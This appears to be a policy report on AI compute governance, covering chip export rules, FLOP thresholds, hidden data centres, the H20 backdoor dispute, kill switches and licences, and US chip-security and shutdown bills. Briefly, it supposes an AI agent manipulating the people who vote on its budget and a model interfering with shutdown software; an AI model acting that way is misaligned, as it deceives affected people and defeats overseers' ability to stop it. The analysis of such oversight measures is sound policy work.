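The remote-access rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires an export licence for advanced chips in data centres anywhere in the world that supply more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). That threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s or 5,070 H20s. At 40 per cent utilisation and 16-bit precision, either set would take a little over a year to do 10²⁵ FLOP. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS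 requires data centres and exporters to check who their customers are, but nothing on the chips enforces the limit.

### Quotas and what a chip can count

TPP measures speed, so a limit on it does not cap the total amount of computation. Other proposals limit the total directly. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for international agreements, four of which set thresholds. The four are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, and a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues.

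| Proposal | Total prohibited above | Speed prohibited above | Licensing or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Toward a Global Regime* | 10²⁵ FLOP | None given | None given |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | None given | 10²² FLOP, or 16 H100s |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁷ FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second |

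At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster running at Aguirre's speed limit would reach the prohibited total in about 290 days, so the limit on the total needs to be enforced separately. A cluster running at Miotti and colleagues' limit would take nearly eight years, by which time its chips would probably be obsolete.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* favours FLOP and FLOP per second as the main trigger because they are simple and objective, and rejects memory traffic and link speed for that role as too variable. The H20 shows what a regulator can miss by ignoring memory. The paper also predicts that better algorithms will make any fixed threshold outdated, and suggests lowering the threshold when a model matches earlier performance with less computation.

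A chip can meter only its own work and cannot by itself detect how many other chips are working on the same model. Limiting a training run to 10²⁵ FLOP would require the authoriser to add up each owner's licences, or the chips to exchange signed records, as in the flexHEG design. A quota could use the TPP unit to cover different number formats. This would count four 4-bit operations as one 16-bit operation, although these may not contribute equally to training.

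Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose a quota for a single AI agent already in use. People affected by the agent contribute to a fund for or against its operation, in a currency separate from computing power. The support on each side is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions, which favours many small contributors over one rich one. Five supporters who give 4 units each produce (5 × 2)² = 100, while one objector who gives 36 units produces only 36. If the difference is large enough, the agent receives

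budget = the smaller of (safety ceiling) and (computation earned by net support)

The budget is a signed licence, and the vote is repeated when the licence expires. Separate evaluations set the safety ceiling, and contributions cannot raise it.

This is a mathematical model that has not been implemented in a working system. Chandra and colleagues exclude agents that could do catastrophic or irreversible harm, and regard an agent's ability to manipulate its own voters as the main unsolved problem. They measure an agent's computation in tokens, running time and tool use, whereas a chip's meter counts operations without recording which agent used them. The licence would therefore limit the agent only if the agent ran on chips reserved for it.

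### Chips that nobody is counting

Each of these limits depends on the authoriser knowing about the chips or on the chips carrying a working control. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into keeping known facilities within the rules, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as thresholds drop, because a smaller computation fits in a smaller building.

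They cite figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. The total-work formula shows what hidden facilities of different sizes could do at 40 per cent utilisation:

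| Hidden chips (H100 equivalents) | What is visible from outside | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers | 3 days | 29 days |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100 | A 12-metre container | 290 days | 8 years |

Satellite images reveal most facilities of 10,000 chips or more, unless someone is hiding them. A facility slightly too small to find this way could therefore exceed the ceiling in *Toward a Global Regime* in just over a month. The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single open-source analysis, and Koopmanschap and Barten accept that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

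*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) describes how the cost of reproducing an AI capability falls after somebody first demonstrates it, as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. If the computation needed for a dangerous capability fell tenfold, a hidden site with 100 chips could do what had previously taken 1,000.

Koopmanschap and Barten class offline licensing as a way to control known facilities, but a working licence check would also stop hidden chips once their allowance ran out. None of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch's count is publicly known to have such a check, so a regulator would still have to find them to control them.

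## The H20 dispute and the supplier's power over a chip

Buyers may also worry about undisclosed controls. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the risk of "backdoors", hidden ways to access or control a system, in the H20, the slower chip Nvidia had designed for China. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* reported that the regulator cited Chinese laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and told the company to explain the risks and submit supporting documents. The United States had let Nvidia resume H20 sales about two weeks earlier, according to Fortune (2025).

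The regulator gave two reasons in a statement quoted by TRT World. It said that American lawmakers had called for tracking and location functions in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The statement did not name the experts or identify any circuit, firmware version or test result. The lawmakers' demand, if anything, suggests that the chips did not yet have tracking functions, since lawmakers would have little reason to call for functions that already existed.

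The claim about maturity could mean that the H20 contained a remote shutdown, or only that Nvidia could build one. Published American research offers some support for the second reading. In December 2024 CNAS wrote that leading firms' chips already had many of the features needed for on-chip controls, and that existing software for the H100 might support a rough check of a chip's location. But it wanted more research before anyone used such controls for higher-stakes purposes, and in 2026 Ansari still found no working prototype of a built-in off-switch.

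Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody "any means for remote access or control". In early August, David Reber, the company's chief security officer, repeated the denial at greater length in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Neither the accusation nor the denial came with evidence that an outsider could check, such as an independent audit of the H20.

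A summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law, and some Chinese commentators spoke only conditionally about backdoor risks. Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of China's industry ministry, discussed what would follow if the chips "really have backdoor risks", according to CTILS's *Experts* (2025).

Nvidia now openly offers technology for the tracking that the regulator complained about. Its Fleet Intelligence tool, introduced in 2025, lets customers prove the identity and location of their GPUs. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States. The tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Three days later Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate Banking Committee that the tool was meant to detect and prevent smuggling. His written testimony, *Statement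 of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), does not mention remote shutdown.

In 2025 Reber contrasted hardware switches with optional software that works with the user's knowledge and consent. Fleet Intelligence will no longer be optional for these customers, although Nvidia describes it only as a way to verify chips, not to stop them.

### Single points of failure and the Clipper chip

Reber argued that a built-in kill switch would be a single point of failure, meaning one part whose misuse or breakdown could stop a whole system. Nvidia GPUs are used in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems as well as AI data centres, so anyone who took over the switch could do a great deal of harm. Reber said good security relies on several layers of protection, so that no single flaw is enough to compromise a system. Governments and companies worked together to remove the processor flaws known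 as Spectre and Meltdown, whereas a kill switch, in Reber's view, would deliberately add a flaw.

This argument is strongest against a chip that stops on command, because anyone who stole the key could stop every chip within reach that accepted it. With expiring licences, a thief could use a stolen key to keep chips running but not to stop them. To stop them, an attacker would have to interrupt renewals, for example by destroying the authoriser's keys, and the chips would keep working until their allowances ran out. The renewal system is still a single point of failure, but its users might have days or weeks to repair it.

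Nvidia's chips already have a single point of failure in the key that signs their firmware. Someone who stole that key could sign firmware that disabled a chip, though somebody would still have to install it. Chip makers accept this risk because a chip that ran unsigned firmware would be easier to attack. A licence key would be another secret for them to protect.

Nvidia has sometimes built limits into its products. Its 2021 mining limiter slowed cards against their owners' wishes. The limiter affected only mining programs and needed no remote command, so it was not a kill switch, but it fits poorly with Reber's heading, "Hard-Coded, Single-Point Controls Are Always a Bad Idea".

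Reber's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications. The government kept copies of the keys in escrow so that officials could decrypt users' communications. Security researchers found fundamental flaws in the system, and Reber wrote that the mere existence of government backdoors undermined confidence in the system.

CNAS also cites Clipper, but as a design to avoid. It contrasts it with Apple's Secure Enclave, a security processor that lets only legitimate firmware run and helps deter theft. CNAS had written in its first report that on-chip governance does not require secret monitoring of users or insecure backdoors. On this view, buyers could accept a control if the maker disclosed it, limited it to one function and let outsiders audit it.

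A licence check would do a different kind of harm from Clipper. Anyone who obtained Clipper's escrowed keys could listen to private conversations without the speakers knowing. A licence check needs no access to the data on a chip, and an owner would soon notice its misuse because the chip would slow down or stop.

But Clipper failed even though the government announced the escrow system and kept only the encryption algorithm secret. Customers knew that officials could get the keys, and many objected to that. Reber makes the same objection to a switch the buyer knows about, comparing it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake in case they decide that the customer should not be driving. Disclosure and audits can reassure a buyer about spying and hidden flaws, but they leave the buyer dependent on the dealer. Whether the buyer has consented to this depends largely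 on whether another dealer sells a comparable car without the remote control.

### Firmware, licences and commands

People use "kill switch" for several different powers that a supplier or government might have over a chip after its sale:

| Power | What its holder can do | How the owner can limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Signing firmware | Change the chip's behaviour through an update | Decline the update |
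| Issuing licences | Let the chip slow or stop by refusing renewal | Keep spare licences, while they last |
| Commanding the chip remotely | Slow or stop it at once | Keep the chip off outside networks |

Nvidia signs the firmware for its chips, and secure boot lets it alone decide what each new version does. The company denies that it can command the chips remotely, but an update could add a way of receiving commands, a speed limit or a licence check. Petrie's firmware scheme relies on this control over updates to add licensing to chips that customers already own.

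An owner who declines an update avoids the new limit, but the drawbacks grow over time. The chip keeps its known security faults, newer software may not work with it, and the owner may fail a customer's or regulator's attestation check. An owner who has installed an update and advanced the rollback counter cannot return to the earlier firmware. Declining updates also does not protect against a function that was already in the firmware when the chip arrived.

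A chipmaker that signs the firmware may also have power over the authoriser that issues licences. Petrie's 2024 scheme keeps the regulator's public key in the firmware, so the chipmaker could release a version that accepts a different key or has no licence check. Petrie's later security blocks fix the key in the wiring, so the chipmaker loses this power once the chip leaves the factory, unless it has kept a way to change the blocks.

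Remote commands are the easiest of these powers for an owner to limit. A buyer worried about the H20 could have run it in a data centre with no outside connection, so that no command could reach it. That would not stop a hidden timer. A company that rents out its chips over the internet also cannot isolate them so easily.

### Who would issue the licences

Petrie left the choice of licensing body open but thought it should probably not be the chipmaker, which has a conflict of interest. It might approve a doubtful customer because refusing a licence could bring bad publicity and lose that customer's next order. It could also abuse the power by charging for renewals or by treating customers worse if they also bought from a rival. Petrie would still let chipmakers distribute licences through their existing servers, with a regulator making the decisions.

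The exporting government has the strongest reason to refuse licences for smuggled chips, but foreign buyers would also have the most to fear from its control. During a trade dispute, it could stop a foreign company's chips by not renewing their licences. Letting the chipmaker decide might not reassure those buyers, because the government could order a company within its jurisdiction to refuse a renewal.

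Buyers might trust their own government more, and that government could use licences to enforce its rules on AI. But the exporting country could not rely on that government to cut off smuggled chips, particularly if the chips were helping with a government project.

CNAS suggests that creating a licence could require the agreement of several parties, including governments and companies, so that no single party could approve a customer alone. As with the flexHEG rules, though, each of those parties could also block a licence by refusing to sign it.

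Petrie notes that the licensing body could also ask applicants who owns the chips, where they are and what the owner uses them for. A foreign company might object to reporting this to another country's government even if it never expected to be refused a licence.

### Looking for an undeclared switch

A buyer who doubted Nvidia's denial would have to examine the chip's design, the finished chip and the firmware. Ordinary tests can show that a chip does what its maker promised, but they can't rule out undisclosed functions.

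Auditors would therefore need the design. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that international inspectors evaluate chip designs and then confirm that a few randomly selected chips match them. The inspectors might have to repeat such tests throughout the design process. An audit of the licence circuit alone would miss a second switch elsewhere on the chip, so the chipmaker would have to reveal the whole design, including some of its most valuable secrets. Publishing the design of a separate guarantee processor, as the flexHEG developers recommend, would reveal fewer of those secrets but could not rule out a switch inside the accelerator.

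Imaging can show whether the factory followed the design. In an experiment described by All About Circuits, one team made small changes to the design files of four chips that had already been manufactured. A second team compared the files with electron-microscope images of the chips' lowest layers and found 37 of the 40 changes among about 3.4 million logic cells. The three it missed all involved the 28-nanometre chip, which had the smallest features of the four.

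This is a good result, but an AI accelerator would be much harder to check. Even assuming ten transistors per cell, the four test chips together had about 34 million transistors, compared with 80 billion in one H100, whose features are also smaller. The imaging also destroys the chip, so for now a buyer can image only samples and has to assume that the other chips match them. Becker, one of the researchers, told COMPAMED that methods similar to X-rays had shown some early success and might in future avoid destroying the chip.

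A supplier that wanted to disable a whole fleet would have to put the switch in most of the chips, so even a few samples would probably include it. If only 1 per cent of the chips had the switch, the buyer would have to destroy about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance of sampling one that did. Recognising the switch would be harder, because if it was part of the original design, the finished chip would match the design files and only an audit of those files could reveal it.

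Attestation adds little if the buyer suspects the chipmaker. An attestation report can identify the firmware a chip is running, but not what that firmware does or how the circuits are designed. The chipmaker also designed the hardware that produces the report, and it vouches for the key used to sign it. Publishing the firmware's source code would help if outsiders could compile it into the exact version identified in the report. They would also have to check every update.

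*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the defences available from design to manufacture and finds that no single technique gives sufficient protection. It recommends combining several, with the strictest checks for the chips whose compromise would do the most damage. It identifies the complexity of manufacturing and the concentration of the supply chain as obstacles, and proposes neutral verification bodies and ways of sharing data without exposing private information. The paper offers a framework but does not demonstrate that these checks would find a hidden switch in an advanced accelerator.

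Most buyers could not do this work themselves, and Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* asks why they should trust someone else to do it. Settling the H20 dispute this way would have required Nvidia to give its design files to a laboratory that both Washington and Beijing accepted. Even then, a clean result would only have made a hidden switch less likely.

### Would foreign buyers leave?

Reber warned that kill switches would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". CNAS predicts nearly the opposite, arguing that broad export controls already encourage foreign companies to remove American firms from their supply chains, and that on-chip controls could let the government replace some bans with narrower rules. The two predictions assume different alternatives to a controlled chip. A licence requirement would leave customers worse off if they could otherwise buy an unrestricted Nvidia chip, but those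 who could otherwise buy none might welcome it.

China provides the main evidence, because Nvidia lost most of its business there. Huang told the Associated Press that the company had about 95 per cent of the market before the export controls. *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) reports that Huawei and other Chinese companies had overtaken Nvidia by June 2026. That August, China began admitting limited numbers of the more powerful H200 (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026), but Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue there (Stan, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*, 2026). In November its acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said that Nvidia would stop selling the H200 in China (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

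The security accusation probably explains only a small part of this decline. The Associated Press emphasises the American controls, which first stalled sales, and Beijing's encouragement of domestic chips. If Chinese officials had thought a hidden switch likely, they would have had little reason to admit any H200s a year after the summons. James also reported that ByteDance and Tencent each had permission from the United States to buy up to about 100,000 H200s, but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. A hidden switch would also threaten the chips kept abroad, so the restriction looks at least partly like protection for Chinese chipmakers. Demand for Nvidia's chips was also strong enough to sustain smuggling, which Huang called too complex a problem for any one company to stop.

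The H20 dispute shows how little evidence a government needs to question a foreign chip. China's regulator cited proposals by American lawmakers and remarks by unnamed experts. It would have had a much stronger case if the chip had contained a declared licence check under American control. Nobody has publicly shown that the H20 had a switch, so the dispute can't be used to estimate how many sales a supplier would lose by including one.

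Nvidia's withdrawal also shows why buyers might worry about licences even if they trust the supplier's present intentions. H20s and H200s already in China can keep running without Nvidia's help because they do not need a renewed licence. If they had needed monthly licences, their owners would have depended on an authoriser to keep issuing them in a market that the supplier had left.

The Fleet Intelligence requirement may provide better evidence about buyers elsewhere. Neoclouds outside the United States can accept it or buy more chips from Nvidia's rivals. If most accept it, that would suggest they will tolerate location checks, though they might still refuse a chip that someone else could shut down.

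## United States bills on chip security and emergency shutdown

Since 2025 Congress has been considering a bill that would require exporters of AI chips to verify where the chips end up. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it that May as the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a House version a week later. The bill would not make a chip's operation depend on a licence. A separate bill of July 2026 would let the government order AI models slowed or shut down.

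### From a check on the chip to a check on the owner

Cotton's bill gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require a location check on every covered chip before anyone exported it or transferred it within a foreign country. The mechanism for this check could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical safeguard, but the chip had to be "outfitted with" it.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version 42–0 on 26 March 2026 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). According to the provisions quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a chip would have to be "secured by" a mechanism that "enables reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted", and periodic inspections at the buyer's site would qualify. *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (Congressional Budget Office, 2026) lists legal attestations and location trackers as other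 possibilities. The Commerce Department would choose among them, so an exporter might be able to comply without changing the chip.

Huizenga revised the text again in June, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The three versions compare as follows:

| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic requirement | Location check on the chip | Any mechanism that reliably verifies diversion | The same, in line with a Commerce Department study |
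| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year |
| Reporting | Exporters must report credible signs of diversion or tampering | Commerce must require reports of failed checks | Commerce may require reports of failed checks |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 2 years, then yearly for 3 years |
| Acting on that study | Commerce must require mechanisms it finds appropriate, within 2 years | Commerce may require them, within 2 years | Commerce may require them, within 2 years |

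If the March or June version became law in December 2026, the basic requirement would be due by December 2027. Stronger mechanisms might not follow until the end of 2030, and the Secretary could decide against them altogether.

The range of chips covered also changed. The May 2025 text covers four categories on the US export control list, including advanced chips and the computers that contain them. The Congressional Budget Office describes the chips in the March version only as advanced AI chips. Huizenga's June text limits the requirement to products designed or marketed for data centres, and excludes ordinary central processors and network switches. It also exempts chips inside the United States.

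All three versions apply the basic requirement when a chip is exported or later transferred. A chip that is already abroad and stays with its owner would therefore not need a new mechanism, although the May and June texts would let Commerce verify the location of chips exported earlier.

### Inspections, company statements and location signals

Inspections do not depend on any function of the chip and can reveal more than its location, such as a broken seal. But Rehman, a blogger without legal training, makes a good point that the word "periodic" does not require inspectors to come at random or at short notice, so an owner who knew the date could prepare. Aarne and Petrie's sampling calculation for flexHEG also assumes that inspectors choose devices at random.

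A company could instead attest from time to time that it can account for all its chips. The June text limits this option to companies with headquarters in the United States, their subsidiaries, and entities that Commerce considers reliable. American companies and their subsidiaries must also certify that they keep continuous, secure control of the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal. This option would suit an American cloud company with its own data centres abroad much better than a company that sells chips to a foreign operator and then has no control over them.

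The third option is for the chip to exchange messages with a trusted server at a known place. The server sends a challenge, the chip returns a signed reply, and the server measures how long the round trip takes. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. If the server were in Singapore, the chip could not be in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometres away.

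A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location. If the reply took 100 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 15,000 kilometres away, or in the next building on a congested network. This method can confirm that a chip is near an approved site, but a failed check does not show that somebody has smuggled it. The March and June texts account for this by referring to mechanisms that "fail to confirm" that a chip has not been diverted, and by allowing reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism.

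Like attestation, the check relies on the chip's signing key staying secret. In a letter, Senator Cotton's office argues for location verification but grants that "no tool is foolproof".

### Slowing or disabling a smuggled chip

None of the three basic requirements would slow or disable a smuggled chip. Cotton's 2025 text came closest, because it would have required Commerce, working with the Secretary of Defense, to examine "methods to modify the functionality" of "illicitly acquired" chips as part of the later study. The text does not define "modify the functionality", which could mean throttling a chip, stopping it completely or blocking particular programs.

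The study would also have examined ways of checking what a chip was computing. For each method, officials would have estimated the cost, the effect on performance, the risk of new security flaws, and how much an attacker would have to spend to defeat it at scale. Commerce would then have had to require any mechanism it judged appropriate, so a throttle could have become mandatory within about three years of the bill's passage without another vote in Congress.

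The March version kept a later stage for "enhanced" mechanisms but let Commerce decide whether to require them. Huizenga's June revision also dropped modified functionality and workload checks from the list of things to study. It kept methods of preventing tampering and any other method the Secretary thinks appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. Officials could still study throttling under that last item but would not have to.

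The June text also includes a rule of interpretation that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing means that a chip works only inside an approved area. A throttle would presumably count as such a mechanism, because it reduces what the chip can do. A further rule is that the text does not direct the Secretary to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware.

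Supporters cite the kill-switch clause to answer Nvidia's objections. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* states that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, which is stronger than the wording supports. The clause states that Congress is not directing the Secretary to require kill switches, but it does not prohibit the Secretary from requiring them, and the same text lets the Secretary choose enhanced mechanisms later. A court might still treat the clause as evidence that Congress did not want those mechanisms used as kill switches, but a buyer who wanted a guarantee would need a plain prohibition.

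### What happens after a failed check

A chip that failed its location check would keep running at full speed, but the Commerce Department could investigate the exporter, impose penalties and refuse to license further shipments to the same customer. The Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to lead the government to deny more export licences.

An export licence permits a company to ship a chip, while an operating licence permits the chip to run. Refusing an export licence can prevent the next delivery but does not affect chips that have already arrived. A smuggler who never planned to apply for another export licence might lose very little from a refusal, although the chips' supplier could lose a great deal.

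A location check could also support an operating licence, if a later law required one. The authoriser would renew a chip's licence only after a recent successful check, and a chip that failed the check would stop or slow down when its allowance ran out. If someone smuggled 1,000 chips the day after they received 30-day licences, the chips could do about 10²⁴ FLOP in the remaining 29 days, on the assumptions used earlier for an H100-class chip, and would then stop. With a location check alone, the chips could do that much every month until they wore out.

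But combining the two would make false alarms more harmful. If a network fault blocked a location check, the result under the bill might be a report and some questions from an official, whereas such a licence could stop an honest owner's chips unless the authoriser accepted an inspection in place of the check.

### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip makers, opposed the bill on 3 March 2026, about three weeks before the committee vote. In *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), its president, John Neuffer, objected to "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warned that rushing to require unproven features could undermine trust in American chips. In a joint letter, the association, CCIA and other industry groups asked lawmakers to evaluate the proposals with the National Institute of Standards and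 Technology before requiring anything.

All three versions limit the basic requirement to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. Commerce could not use that provision to require on-chip location checks if they were infeasible. The March text also permits inspections as an alternative to on-chip mechanisms, which removes much of the objection to mandating them. The association's concern about cost is harder to dismiss, because an official might consider a technique feasible even if a manufacturer found it expensive or unreliable.

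Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, gave a very different account of Nvidia's position on 12 November. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately accepted that the company could implement the safeguards. He described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", but said they never put it in writing. Nvidia, which belongs to the Semiconductor Industry Association, did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

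Foster wants the bill to pass, and nobody else has confirmed the conversation. Nvidia's own product is better evidence. When the company announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, it confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. By Huang's Senate testimony a year later, Nvidia was presenting it as a tool against smuggling.

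Checking a chip's location therefore appears feasible, but neither Foster's account nor Nvidia's announcement establishes how well the check would withstand an owner determined to falsify it.

Huang's testimony also shows why an exporter might need better evidence than its own judgement of a customer. Asked about Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, which recent media reports had linked to possible diversion, Huang said he had not believed that the company was diverting chips to China and that Nvidia would keep investigating. A regular location check might have given Nvidia and the government an earlier reason to ask where the chips were, though it would not have shown what Megaspeed intended.

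The government's costs would be small. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Bureau of Industry and Security to need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff, at an average of $240,000 a year each, or $12 million in total from 2026 to 2031. This excludes what chip makers would spend on the mechanisms. The office does not count conditions attached to an export licence as a mandate on companies, because exporters cannot presume that the government will approve one.

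Huizenga's June revision moved further towards the industry's position. Commerce would have to consult companies and outside experts, report to Congress within 210 days and propose regulations within 270. The requirements could differ by region and by company. Commerce could also waive them if, among other conditions, they burdened American competitiveness too heavily and enough foreign chips were available without such controls. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice of a waiver and the figures behind its decision. These provisions make an unworkable requirement less likely, but they also give a reluctant administration several ways to weaken the requirement.

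### Into the defence bill

Lawmakers often attach other measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets US military policy, because it nearly always passes. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported on a move to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills to the act. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

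Negotiators released a combined text of the defence bill late on 8 December that includes the Chip Security Act, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. On 9 December the bill was due to go to the House Rules Committee and then to both chambers for final votes. The Chip Security Act was therefore close to passing but not yet law. Negotiators can change a measure when they add it to the defence bill, so what Commerce would have to do may differ from the March and June versions.

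### Ordering a model to slow down or stop

The bipartisan bill of July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order AI models throttled or shut down. Such an order is much closer to the purpose of Ma and Forzani's circuits than a location check is, but a company that wanted to obey it would not need special circuits. The company could refuse new requests, limit how many it accepted, or switch off servers. Moving a model from 10,000 chips to 2,000 would cut its total output by about 80 per cent, roughly the same reduction that the strongest simulated throttles cause in a single program.

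A throttle in the chip would matter more if the operator refused the order, or if the model had interfered with the software meant to stop it. If the operator refused, the government could slow the chips directly only if it could trigger the throttle itself, with the kind of remote command that Nvidia's Reber argued against. Waiting for operating licences to expire would often take too long in an emergency.

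The shutdown power and the Chip Security Act would also cover different machines. The June version of the Act applies only to chips abroad. A shutdown order would be easiest to enforce against companies operating in the United States, where officials can identify the operator and go to court. Neither a location check nor an order to an American company would stop a copy of a model from running on smuggled chips in a country that refused to cooperate.
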